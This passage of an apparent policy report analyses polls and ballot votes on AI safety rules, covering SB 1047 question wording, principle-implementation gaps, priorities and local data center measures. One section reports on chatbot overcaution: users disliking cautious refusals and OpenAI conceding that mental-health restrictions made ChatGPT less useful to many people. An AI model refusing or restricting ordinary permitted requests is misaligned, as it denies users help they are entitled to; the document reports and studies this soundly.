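Many respondents probably had no opinion of SB 1047 until a pollster described it. Rosenblatt found that 87% of likely voters had recently heard "a lot" or "some" about AI, but this doesn't show that they had heard about the bill. In the July survey, 59% supported SB 1047 and 22% were unsure. Later in the same survey, 47% said their representatives should vote for it and 38% were unsure. People with firm views on the bill would be more likely to answer both questions the same way.

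People who don't already have an opinion on a bill rely mostly on the poll question to form one. A one-sided question therefore shifts answers about an unfamiliar bill far more than answers about abortion or gun control, where most people already know the other side's arguments.

Respondents may still have had relevant convictions. The same person can want protection from biological weapons and not want the state to ruin small businesses. David Binder Research's question raised the first concern, and Bold Decision's raised the second. Senator Wiener complained to The American Prospect that Bold Decision had described "a made-up bill no one is authoring". If he was right, its respondents may have answered sincerely and sensibly about that bill, but their answers are weak evidence of what they thought of the real one.

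One-sided descriptions can also raise support for something unpopular. In May 2026, Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2026) described a data center as a facility that powers high-speed internet for remote work, education, telehealth and streaming, without mentioning AI, electricity or water. In that survey, 49% favored a new data center in their community and 40% opposed it. In a survey that began about six weeks later, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found 61% opposed to a local data center. Some of the difference may be a real change of opinion, because Annenberg's figures show opposition rising quickly that year.

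### The pull of agreement

Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads to them, because it is polite or takes less effort than thinking of an objection. Researchers call this acquiescence, or agreement bias. A pollster can measure it by giving half the sample the opposite statement. If majorities agree with both statements, many respondents were agreeing out of habit.

Agreement bias may have raised the highest figures in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which reports on a survey of 1,007 likely voters nationwide on June 10 and 11, 2026. Eighty-six percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. Respondents heard no counterargument to either statement. Eighty-four percent agreed with an item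 that combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control of AI and that Congress should ensure someone addresses it, so respondents who accepted only one claim could not say so.

The institute did not test reversed statements, so the size of the bias toward agreeing is unknown. The bias is unlikely to account for most of the agreement, since only 6% to 8% of respondents disagreed with each of the three statements. It could also add some support when a pollster asks whether people "support or oppose" a bill. In the Bold Decision poll, it would have increased support for the bill, so it cannot explain the opposition.

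### What the alternative is

A forced choice avoids agreement bias, but the answer depends on both options. The June 2026 survey shows how much, because the institute asked about two bans, each paired with a different alternative. One ban would have made it illegal to build AI more powerful than today's until research proved it safe, and the other would have kept new data centers out of the respondent's community. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) has the full wording and results.

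| Ban | Alternative | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More powerful AI | No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| More powerful AI | Required safety measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with no AI-specific rules | 57% | 21% | 22% |
| Local data centers | Data centers with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

The wording of the data center ban was identical in both questions, and the wording of the AI ban was almost identical. Yet support for the data center ban fell by 19 points, and support for the AI ban fell by 42, from 63% to 21%. Someone who favors an AI ban could cite the higher figure as proof that Americans want AI development to stop, and an opponent could cite the lower one as proof that they don't.

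The same voter could give both answers without changing her preferences. Suppose she likes guardrails best, a ban second and no rules least. She picks the ban when the alternative is no rules, and guardrails when they are available. The survey's results fit this ranking, since respondents also preferred data centers with guardrails to data centers without AI-specific rules by 73% to 6%. A forced choice shows which of two options people prefer, but they may not like either one much.

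The AI Policy Institute's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Falls When AI Safety Guardrails are Attached* (2026) overstates the shift. It describes "majority support" for a data center with guardrails, but only 47% chose one over a ban, and 38% still wanted no data center at all. The guardrails included worker retraining and other job protections as well as safety rules, so they may have won over some people who cared mainly about jobs.

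Across eight questions about federal oversight of AI, support in the survey ranged from 59% to 78%. The questions, which the institute calls framings, did not all describe the same policy. The 59% was for government tests focused on national security, after critics' warnings about too much government influence and slower development. The 78% was for required safety measures when the alternative was no regulation, which only 8% chose. That is a weak comparison, since few of the bill's critics in California asked for no regulation. Milder alternatives did better: 22% preferred voluntary review of new models to required review, and 24% preferred safety standards written by companies to standards set by the government. The institute's interest in regulation is a reason to examine its choice of alternatives closely, but oversight was also much more popular than the moderate ones.

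Leaving a condition out of a question can have a similar effect. Rosenblatt reported that 51% of likely voters thought safety policy was best handled by the federal government and 25% by the states, and presented this as a reason to doubt SB 1047. A month later, in the joint poll by the AI Policy Institute and Ball, 47% thought California should take the lead if Congress remained inactive, and 34% thought only the federal government should regulate AI. Both results make sense if many voters prefer a federal law but want a state law until Congress passes one. When the institute offered that arrangement as an option in the June 2026 survey, half of likely voters nationwide chose it.

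### How far wording reverses support

The polls on SB 1047 provide little evidence that changing the question turns support into opposition. Only Bold Decision's poll found more opposition than support, and its opponents were still short of a majority. That poll's description of the bill misstated whom it would affect and left out its purpose. Every poll that mentioned catastrophic dangers found at least 59% in favor, including the one that a critic of the bill helped write.

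Support for the bill in these polls ranges from 59% to 78%. The joint poll, which found 62% in favor and 25% opposed, is the best single estimate of Californians' opinion, because the people who designed it disagreed about the bill and their question included arguments from both sides. Campaigners who quoted the figures near 80% exaggerated the bill's lead, though it was large in the joint poll too.

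A majority supported the ban on more powerful AI in one question and only a small minority did in the other, though neither question was hostile to it. The difference could arise without anyone changing their mind, if most people prefer a milder measure to a ban and a ban to doing nothing. Advocates of a strict measure may therefore have wide support only while people think the alternative is to do nothing, and a lawmaker can end that impression by introducing a milder bill.

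Bold Decision's poll is still useful as a rough forecast of what voters might think if they heard only the opponents' case, which can happen when a bill is obscure and its opponents have more money for advertising. After respondents read one hostile paragraph, support was less than half of what it had been in the AI Policy Institute's poll the week before. A real campaign could lower support more by repeating its claims for weeks through people voters trust, or less if supporters answered it. The joint poll is a better guide to what happens when voters hear both sides, and in that poll the bill's lead narrowed but did not disappear.

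SB 1047 never went to a popular vote, so no campaign had to win over the public, and the Chamber's poll was more useful for influencing people in Sacramento. According to The American Prospect, the Chamber got the result into Politico's California newsletter without at first publishing the full questions. Both houses of the legislature still passed the bill.

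## Accepting a principle and rejecting a rule

A principle-implementation gap exists when people support a goal more than a particular rule meant to reach it. The idea comes from research on racial attitudes in the United States. In the 1980s the sociologist Howard Schuman and his colleagues compared surveys going back to the 1940s and found that white Americans' support for the principle of racial equality had risen steadily, but their support for policies to achieve it was much lower. By the early 1980s about nine in ten agreed that black and white children should go to the same schools, but far fewer wanted the federal government to ensure that they did.

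Researchers still argue about the cause of this pattern, which *The Principle-Implementation Gap in Attitudes Towards Racial Equality* describes as an apparent paradox. Some white respondents may have praised equality because it was respectable to do so, while others may have sincerely wanted it but opposed federal compulsion. Black Americans also supported the policies less than the principle, which insincerity is unlikely to explain. So if people supported AI safety more than they supported safety rules, that would not show they were only pretending to want safety.

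### Opposite predictions about AI rules

An older finding, from Lloyd Free and Hadley Cantril's 1967 book *The Political Beliefs of Americans*, points the other way. The book analyzed 1964 Gallup surveys. According to Mayday Bookstore's *The Political Beliefs of Americans* (2017), 75% of respondents agreed that the federal government was responsible for reducing unemployment, yet 76% agreed that any able-bodied person who wanted to work could find a job. If the same people answered both questions, at least half agreed with both. Agreement bias may explain some of this.

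The pattern has lasted, though. *Ideology in America* (Ellis and Stimson, 2012) describes a public that is more likely to call itself conservative than liberal but wants the government to do and spend more. Symbolic opinion is what people think of a broad label, such as "government" or "regulation", and operational opinion is what they think of particular things the government does.

The research on race predicts that specific AI rules will poll worse than "safety", and Free and Cantril's finding predicts that they will poll better than "regulation". Both can be right, because almost everyone likes the word "safety" and many people dislike the word "regulation".

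The 2026 polls fit both. The specific rules that Quinnipiac and Verasight asked about were somewhat less popular than "guardrails" and much more popular than "more regulation" in Navigator's poll, though the questions differ too much for an exact comparison. Conservatives in focus groups run by the research firm Engagious also preferred specific rules to "more regulation".

Polls on guns show that people can support a specific rule without supporting "stricter laws" in general. In January 2016, 77% of Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers, but only 53% wanted stricter gun laws, according to a Yale survey cited in Ballotpedia's *Maine Background Checks for Gun Sales, Question 3 (2016)*. Forty-one percent thought federal law already required checks for every purchase, so they could support checks and still see no need for a new law. People could make the same mistake about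 AI by assuming that companies already have to pass a safety test.

### Why a rule might be less popular than "safety"

The argument that AI safety suffers from a principle-implementation gap has four premises:

1. People who support "safety" have different things in mind.
2. A rule has to settle on one meaning.
3. A rule makes it clearer who will pay or lose out.
4. Someone has to enforce the rule, and voters may distrust whoever it is.

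People mean different things by "safety." To one person it means that nobody can build a weapon with AI's help, and to another that a chatbot won't flirt with her son. Others may think of fraud, or of an AI system that ignores its instructions. A law has to be more specific. SB 1047 focused on catastrophic harm, so it offered little to a voter who was worried about her job.

People don't necessarily oppose a rule that fails to address their main worry. A father who wants chatbots kept away from his children gains little from an audit for biological weapons, but the audit doesn't prevent the restriction he wants, so he may well favor both. This may be why SB 1047 led by 37 points in the joint poll by the AI Policy Institute and Dean Ball, despite its narrow definition of harm.

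Supporters of a goal are more likely to split when they have to choose how to reach it. In 2016 Washington State voted on a carbon tax that would have returned the money through tax cuts. Progressive groups did not support it because they considered the approach too conservative, according to Time's *A Carbon Tax Proposal Failed This Week*. Cascade PBS (2018) described "a profound disagreement over policy instruments" among Americans who might agree on the need to act. Preemption could similarly divide supporters of AI safety.

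### Three policies that went to a vote

Ballot measures are a harder test than polls, because voters decide on an actual rule after hearing a campaign against it. The table gives the record for three policies whose goals had polled well. The gun figures come from Ballotpedia's page on Maine and its *Nevada Background Checks for Gun Purchases Initiative (2014)*, except for Nevada's opinion estimate and result, which come from Grossmann (2022), *When public opinion goes to the ballot box*. The other policies' figures come from Marinescu, Anderson and Shor (2019), *It's Ideology, Stupid*, and McFadden and Lusk (2013), *Effects of Cost and Campaign Advertising on Support for California's Proposition 37*.

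| Measure | Earlier support | Money for | Money against | Yes vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun background checks, Maine, 2016 | 66% in March, 61% in September, 52% in late October | $7.3 million | $1.3 million | 48.2% |
| Gun background checks, Nevada, 2016 | 86%, estimated from surveys | $19.8 million | $6.7 million | 50.4% |
| Carbon tax, Washington, 2016 | 50% in a national survey | $3.2 million | $1.4 million | 40.8% |
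| Carbon tax, Washington, 2018 | 66% in a survey just before the vote | $16.4 million | $31.6 million | 43.4% |
| Labels on genetically modified food, California, 2012 | About 70% until a month before the vote | Almost $11 million | Almost $45 million | 48.6% |

It is unclear which side spent more in the 2016 carbon tax campaign. The Sightline Institute gives nearly the same two sums but attributes the larger one to the opponents, so one source has probably swapped the sides.

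Maine's polls suggest that some support disappeared before most of the campaign happened. In 2013, 90% of residents favored background checks on all gun buyers when asked only about the idea. In March 2016, 66% favored the actual measure. Different pollsters ran these polls three years apart, so the move from an idea to a rule may not explain the whole drop. Support fell another 18 points between March and election day.

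Legal wording probably accounts for part of the loss. The Nevada question began by asking whether to amend "Chapter 202 of the Nevada Revised Statutes". In *Polls vs. initiative results*, Mellman reports that his firm tested several draft descriptions of one measure and support varied by 25 points. He polled for the Nevada campaign and makes his living from polls, so he has reasons to blame the ballot rather than the polls, but a 25-point range is hard to dismiss.

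Voters also tend to prefer the law they already have. Jonathan Robinson, a political data analyst, told Grossmann that he and two political scientists had compared the results of about 200 ballot measures with estimates of opinion in the same states. Estimated support predicted the vote fairly well, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.7, but the most popular proposals fell furthest below their estimates. This happened to both liberal measures and conservative ones, such as parental consent for abortion. In survey experiments, support fell when the question made clear that a yes would change current law, mostly among people who were unsure or weakly in favor.

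Robinson thought this status quo bias explained only some of the difference. Selection may explain more of it. Campaigners put measures on the ballot when the polls look good, and some polls look good because of chance or favorable wording. Measures with such polls would do worse on election day than in the polls even if nobody campaigned against them.

Opponents look for a flaw in the rule without disputing its goal. In Maine's official voter guide, a gun owners' group wrote, "Even if you favor background checks, this bill is fatally flawed." It warned that lending a rifle to a neighbor the night before a hunt could be a crime. A firearms instructor told the Portland Press Herald that he would probably have to pay $400 to borrow and return guns for his classes. Opponents can win votes even when the flaw they describe isn't real. According to Mellman, Nevada's opponents did so by claiming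 that lending a gun to a niece on a hunting trip would be illegal, although the measure exempted such loans.

In California, two polls showed support for food labels falling. About three and a half weeks before the election, after opponents had raised $35 million, supporters led 48.3% to 40.2%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Support for Proposition 37 is slipping, poll finds*. A later poll had them ahead 44% to 42%, according to the paper's *Prop. 37 is in dead heat amid ad blitz*.

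Five weeks before the vote, McFadden and Lusk randomly assigned 1,003 Californians to watch either an opponents' advertisement or a supporters' one. A single viewing of the opponents' advertisement, which attacked the measure's exemptions, cut support from 75% to 59%. The supporters' advertisement made no measurable difference. The study tested only one advertisement from each side, so the opponents may simply have had the better one. *Financing Direct Democracy* (de Figueiredo, Ji and Kousser, 2010), a study of California measures from 1976 to 2004, found that spending had strong effects for both supporters and opponents.

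But money cannot explain the results in Maine and Nevada, where supporters had far more of it. Party loyalty probably explains much of the lost support there. In four states that voted on background checks for guns or ammunition, the results closely resembled the 2016 presidential vote (The Trace, 2022). *GM Labeling Regulation by Plebiscite* (Bovay and Alston, 2016) found that support for Democrats was the main predictor of how California precincts voted on food labels. In Washington, an index of how precincts voted on other ballot measures, such as a higher minimum wage, explained more than 90% of the variation in the carbon vote.

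Marinescu and colleagues found two problems with polls on the carbon tax. Their survey overstated support among Washington residents by 23 points, even though respondents had already seen the campaign and the same survey accurately predicted votes for Congress. The volunteers who took it probably differed from voters in some way the researchers had not measured. Support was also 20 points lower in Washington than among similar people in other states, though Washington residents viewed other environmental policies no more negatively. This suggests that the campaigns reduced support, but it doesn't show whether opponents misled voters or voters learned what the tax involved and disliked it.

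Support for ballot measures often falls during campaigns, but the measures can still pass. *Who Changes Their Minds About Propositions?* (Jarvis, 2013) examined polls on California propositions from 1997 to 2010 and confirmed the conventional wisdom that support declines. Yet background checks passed in three of the four states that The Trace discusses. On some subjects, support in polls carries over to the vote. Eighty-six percent of Maine voters voted to ban foreign spending on elections, and a national survey had found 79% support for the idea, according to The Fulcrum.

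Support in the background-check votes was 22 to 36 points lower than national polls implied. A drop of that size would reduce the 86% support for independent AI safety standards to between 50% and 64%. This estimate is rough because AI rules divide the parties less than guns do, which should make the drop smaller, but fewer people have settled views on them, which could make it larger.

### Who pays, and who enforces

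A cost reduces support much more when respondents would bear it themselves. In September 2012, pollsters for the University of Southern California and the Los Angeles Times told voters that labeling genetically modified food might cost the state up to about $1 million a year, or more, plus possible legal costs. Support fell from about 61% to 56%, according to East County Magazine's *Poll Finds Ballot Measure to Require Labeling of Genetically Modified Foods* (2012).

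That same month, McFadden and Lusk asked supporters whether they would still vote yes if the measure raised food costs by a given percentage, 15% on average. Support fell from 75% of the sample (756 people) to 39% (388). Even at the smallest increases, more than three in ten supporters switched to no. The two costs differ in who pays and also in size, since $1 million a year is less than three cents per Californian.

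The effect of the price was also brief. Later in McFadden and Lusk's survey, the people who had watched the supporters' advertisement answered the voting question again, this time without a price. Seventy-six percent said yes, the same share as at the start. Opponents who want voters to consider the price on election day have to keep reminding them of it.

Support may also depend on who appears to pay. Marinescu and colleagues cite a 2016 survey in which 50% of Americans supported "taxing carbon-based fuels" and a 2018 survey in which 68% supported making fossil fuel companies pay a carbon tax. The years and pollsters differ, but "fuels" could easily make people think of drivers paying the tax at the pump, while the 2018 wording names companies as the ones who pay.

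Most proposed AI safety rules resemble the more popular version, in that AI companies would pay for the audits and write the safety plans, and the public would see no bill. This probably helps explain why specific AI rules poll almost as well as "safety" itself. It also explains why SB 1047's opponents talked about small startups and jobs leaving California, losses that voters might feel.

The evidence that naming an enforcer destroys support is weaker. The state agency proposed in SB 1047 had majority support in the AI Policy Institute's July 2024 survey. In Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, Americans cared much less about who wrote the rules than about what the rules were for. Neither study measured support for an agency under sustained attack, and distrust of government could matter more in a campaign that targeted the agency.

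### Safety features that restrict the user

Companies use the word "safety" both for measures that keep AI from endangering humanity and for limits on what a chatbot tells its users. A rule against endangering humanity restricts developers, and the danger comes from a machine or a criminal somewhere else. When a company limits what a chatbot says, it restricts the person using it, who may also feel that the company suspects her of something.

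Users often dislike such limits when they run into them. Stefan Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Preferences* (2025) analyzed nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. Users chose a refusal on ethical grounds about a quarter as often as an ordinary answer. They chose refusals more often when the request was highly sensitive, such as one for illegal content. People seem to accept refusals when the danger is plain but not when the chatbot is merely being cautious. However, these users were rating answers to their own questions, and they might still want the chatbot to refuse such requests from other people.

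ChatGPT users made a similar complaint in 2025. The parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT sued OpenAI. A week later, in early September, the company said it would send sensitive conversations, such as those in which a user seemed to be in acute distress, to a more cautious reasoning model. When OpenAI began testing the change later that month, some users who had chosen an older model, GPT-4o, protested that the company was switching their messages to another model without asking. Many of them were paying for access to GPT-4o and objected to being treated like children.

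OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded in October that the company's mental health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people with no mental health problems. He said OpenAI would relax the restrictions in most cases because it now had better tools for serious cases. That month, the company estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A safeguard for that group can easily inconvenience many more people because the system can't identify at-risk users perfectly.

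The complaints are poor evidence of what most users thought. People who were satisfied, or who never noticed the switch, had little reason to post about it. The complaints also don't show that anyone opposed protecting people in crisis. Someone could want that protection and still resent it when the system mistakes her sad poem for an emergency.

Age checks create the same conflict between a shared goal and a personal burden. Since July 2025, British law has required pornography sites and some other services to check that visitors are old enough. That summer, Ipsos found that most Britons supported the checks but many were unwilling to share identification to pass them. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would estimate ChatGPT users' ages and might sometimes ask adults for identification. Altman acknowledged that this compromised adults' privacy but thought it was worth doing to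 protect teenagers.

The principle-implementation gap looks real here, though it appears more in people's behavior than in opposition to the rule. A parent may vote for age checks and then refuse to upload her own passport. If enough people do this, a company or government could end up enforcing a popular rule against the people who support it.

Rules for developers can also limit users. A company might comply with a law requiring safeguards against biological weapons by making its chatbot refuse more questions about dangerous diseases, and a nursing student might then get no answer to a homework question. She could sincerely support the law, thinking it concerned only AI companies and terrorists, and learn only later that it affected her.

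### Why "even if it slows development" is a weak test

The high support for independent standards in Quinnipiac's poll shows that supporters don't drop a rule as soon as they hear of a downside, but it doesn't show that they would accept a downside that affected them personally.

Many respondents already wanted AI development to slow down, so telling them that a safety rule would slow it gave them another reason to support the rule. To test their support, a survey would need to mention something they wanted to keep but would lose under the rule.

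The question also left out how long the delay would be and who would suffer from it. Respondents could imagine waiting another year for a better chatbot or waiting for a cancer treatment. Either way, they gave up nothing by saying yes to a pollster. McFadden and Lusk note that people commonly overstate what they would pay in hypothetical surveys, and that researchers sometimes halve the stated amounts to correct for this.

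Still, for some rules, it may be realistic for a survey question to mention no personal burden. Most people would never notice that an outside auditor had examined a company's model, so describing a large burden on them would be as misleading as omitting a real one. But users cannot avoid noticing age checks and refusals.

Pollsters could learn more by randomly varying the price or inconvenience of a safety measure, as McFadden and Lusk did with food prices. They could ask whether people would support required testing if it added two or ten dollars to a monthly AI subscription, or made their chatbot wrongly refuse one request in a hundred. Companies could also measure how many users leave a service after it adds a safeguard, which would show how people behave once the safeguard affects them.

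## Priority, political action and votes

A legislator can safely ignore a majority that won't vote, write letters or give money over an issue. If a rule's opponents do these things and its supporters don't, the rule can fail even when polls show that most people support it.

### Quiet politics

Business tends to win on issues that voters ignore. The political scientist Culpepper (2011) calls this pattern "quiet politics" in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*. He studied the rules on corporate control, such as those governing takeovers, in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow the subject, and legislators know much less about it than company managers do. Legislators tend to defer to the managers, who also have the better lobbyists. Culpepper thinks business gets its influence mainly from this deference and lobbying, not from campaign donations.

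According to *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the theory, parties have a reason to move toward what voters want when an issue is salient. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), Culpepper finds that business power falls as salience rises.

AI regulation resembles takeover law in that it is technical and legislators depend on the companies for much of what they know about it. But quiet politics explains only part of what happened to SB 1047, since business was divided over the bill and both houses of the legislature passed it. The veto fits the theory better, because opponents had to convince only one person while most voters weren't watching, but Governor Newsom may simply have believed the reasons he gave.

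A scandal can end quiet politics suddenly. In the interview *Populism Is Democracy's Way of the People Telling Elites to 'Listen Harder'*, Culpepper compares scandals to earthquakes that release built-up pressure, and he discusses AI regulation among other cases. But public anger at business doesn't extend to every issue. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), published a decade after his book, concludes that quiet politics persisted.

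### Who acts on an opinion

Schuman and Presser (1981), in *The Attitude-Action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, used a national survey from the 1970s to test the common explanation that popular gun control proposals fail because opponents care more. They asked people whether they favored requiring a police permit to buy a gun and how strongly they felt about it. Supporters felt slightly more strongly than opponents.

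In *The Gun Control Paradox*, Schuman and Presser report a survey that asked whether people had ever written to a public official about gun permits or given money to an organization concerned with the issue. Most of the public supported permits, but opponents were the clear majority of those who had acted. Opponents were also more likely to say the issue would affect their vote, though Schuman and Presser caution that this question was hypothetical. When researchers repeated the survey in 2011, the gap in letters and donations was larger than in 1978, according to Washington Monthly.

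Strong feelings therefore don't explain why opponents acted more, but organization may. Schuman suggested that opponents would be quicker to act again if a group such as the National Rifle Association contacted them. Someone who gets a message with the legislator's phone number on the day of a vote needs much less determination to act than someone who has to find out about the vote on their own.

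Suppose a district has 100 voters, of whom 80 favor a rule, 10 oppose it and 10 have no opinion. If one in 20 supporters and half the opponents write to their legislator, the legislator gets four letters for the rule and five against it, even though voters favor it by eight to one. Suppose also that two supporters and four opponents would change their vote over the issue. The legislator would then lose a net two votes by backing the rule, which matters if the last election was close.

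In this example, opponents have to be more than eight times as likely to act as supporters before most of the mail opposes the rule. With the 86% to 9% split that Quinnipiac found on independent AI safety standards, they would have to be nearly ten times as likely. Gun owners stand to lose something they own and use, but few members of the public have as much to lose from an audit of an AI company, so many letters from ordinary opponents seem unlikely. Pressure against AI rules is more likely to come from companies and their lobbyists, as in Culpepper's account, and they can apply it without help from voters.

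### Where AI ranks

AI rose faster than any other issue in Navigator Research's 2026 polling but stayed well below the top issues. Navigator asked Americans to pick the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, about level with crime and taxes. More people picked inflation and the cost of living (61%), jobs and the economy (44%), and health care (41%).

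The share of people who picked AI as a priority tripled in those ten months, while support for more regulation rose only six points. Some of those who picked AI may have wanted Congress to speed up its development, or may have been thinking about jobs, so the 21% can't be read as the share who put safety rules first.

How important AI seemed in the midterm elections of November 3, 2026 depended heavily on what pollsters asked. The pollster Lundry (2026) compares several voter surveys in *Data Center Doldrums*, and Mills (2026) reports another, by the Republican firm Cygnal, in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The table shows these results alongside Navigator's October figure.

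| Pollster | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal | What drove your vote | AI 1%, last on the list |
| TrueDot | Most important of 15 issues in your vote | Data centers 3%, 14th |
| Navigator | Top five issues for the president and Congress | AI 21% |
| AP Voter Poll | How important AI data centers were | About 25% "crucial" |
| NBC News exit poll | How much AI and data centers mattered in your vote for Congress | 23% crucial, 33% major |

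These results can all be right. A voter who ranks AI sixth isn't counted in the first three figures, but she may truthfully tell NBC that it was a major factor. "Most important" questions count only the few people who put an issue first, while "does it matter" questions also count those who care about it along with many other issues. A legislator who wants to know whether she could lose the next election over an issue needs the first kind of question, although it misses voters who would vote against her over a bad record on their second or third concern.

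Questions about whether an issue matters also encourage people to exaggerate. In a survey that OpenAI paid for, TrueDot randomly split respondents into two halves. It asked one half how much a candidate's stance on data centers swayed them, and 57% chose "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether such stances had swayed them at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% said data centers had influenced their vote. OpenAI might have preferred the lower figure, but a random split is hard to bias, and the 24-point difference shows that many people will call an issue important if the question is worded as though it is.

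NBC's respondents could call any number of issues important, and more of them did so for government corruption (90%), the cost of living (89%), the war in Iran (74%) and immigration enforcement (73%) than for data centers. This weakens the conclusion that Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) drew from the exit polls, that data centers were a top issue for most voters.

Voters can rank AI as a low priority and still want politicians to act against AI companies. Mills reports that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

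### From changed minds to action

Campaigners often assume that convincing people of a danger will lead them to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, tested that link in two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Each participant talked with an AI model for about seven minutes. In the treatment group, the model tried to persuade the participant to sign one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the control group, it discussed a neutral topic. To count as having signed, people had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organization behind the petition.

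The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. But the versions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. With so few versions, the researchers could have missed a moderate correlation, but they could detect a strong one, such as the 0.87 correlation in the first experiment between how much people said they had learned and how much their opinions changed.

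Filling the conversation with facts about the issue was one of the best ways to change opinions, but in the second experiment it was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points. The most effective strategy raised signing by 23.7 points by letting the model combine all the others, which included helping people plan how they would act and getting them to agree to small steps first.

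Opinions changed mostly among people who hadn't already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, but the result makes sense, since people who are already convinced need only a chance to act. It suggests that for AI rules, which most Americans already favor, asking supporters to act may achieve more than explaining the danger again.

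Signing a petition is easy, though, and the researchers paid people to take part. Outside an experiment, few people would spend seven minutes talking to a campaign's chatbot. The experiments also did not test whether anyone would change their vote.

### The data center votes

Americans have voted directly on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters took the restrictive side on 40 of 41 local measures on November 3, 2026. They approved 27 measures that limited data centers or expressed opposition to them, including five full bans and 12 partial ones, and defeated 13 that would have helped data centers or expressed support for them. Six local votes earlier in the year had all gone the same way.

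Lundry, who ran a separate tracker, counted 47 measures, of which the restrictive side won 46. This count differs from Bonatesta's partly because it includes seven moratoriums in Maine, where Bonatesta lists three. The restrictive side's median share of the vote was about 77%, and it won 73% of the roughly 260,000 votes cast. Lundry's averages by type of measure are below.

| Type of measure | Number | Average restrictive vote |
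|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether people want data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power threshold | 14 | 71% |
| Process rules that don't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
| Financial conditions on a data center seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where about 75% of the 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing before large industrial projects could be approved. The rule would have covered data centers but didn't name them.

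In Wilmington, Ohio, residents gathered enough signatures to put four data center rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned all four by about 80%. In Piqua, another Ohio city, voters recalled the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed a $1 billion data center for Meta, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026).

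Voters' reasons were mostly practical. In TrueDot's survey, higher electricity bills were the most common worry about data centers (23%), followed by harms from AI and strain on the power grid (15% each) and water use (13%). Twenty-eight percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23% who cited the facilities themselves. Mahoney reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. An organizer in northern Florida told him that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door he knocked on.

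### What the votes say about AI rules

One reading of these votes is that people vote the way they answer polls when a measure is concrete and local. In NBC's exit poll, 76% of voters nationwide opposed a data center in their community, and the median local vote against data centers was 77%. Support for gun background checks, by contrast, was 22 to 36 points lower in actual votes than in national polls.

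Voters' usual preference for existing law can't explain the difference. It would have helped opponents of data centers where a "no" kept them out, but most of the measures needed a "yes" to a new restriction, and the full bans still averaged 78%. Selection is a bigger problem, because measures reached the ballot where residents were angry enough to collect signatures or officials were worried enough to act. Opposition to data centers in those towns was therefore probably above the national average before any campaign began. Support for the measures may have been lower in the vote than it would have been in a local poll, without the results showing it. But a large drop is unlikely, because the average ban could have lost more than 20 points and still passed.

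On the other reading, the votes were about electricity, land and water, and show little about rules for AI models. Lundry takes this view and argues that a data center was the part of the rising cost of living that people could see and vote against. People can oppose a data center next door without having an opinion on how companies should test their models. Lundry cites a Stockton University poll in which New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 65% opposed one in their own town. If fear of AI had been the main reason, location should have mattered less, because criminals in New Jersey can use a model trained in Ohio as easily as one trained in New Jersey.

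Feelings about AI still played some part. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor quoted by Mills, thought that wider anxiety about AI influenced how people saw data centers, though he also considered their practical objections reasonable. In Cygnal's focus groups, people called data centers "soulless" and wondered whether they would expand surveillance. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, fewer people wanted a local ban when the alternative included AI guardrails, which would not have satisfied people who objected only to the noise.

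The second reading is closer to the truth, but the votes offer a hint about how AI rules might fare. Most AI safety measures set conditions on an industry rather than ban it, and the closest equivalents on the ballot were the process rules and the measure in Perry, Ohio. Perry's measure, which required the developer of a very large data center to post a bond before getting a tax break, passed with 87% of the vote. The process rules, which named no industry, averaged 51%, or 57% without Harwood. Voters may find conditions easier to support when they know who must meet them. This is only a guess, because there were so few measures and the towns differ in many other ways. If it is right, an AI bill that names the largest AI companies would get more support than one that describes a procedure.

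### The midterm campaigns

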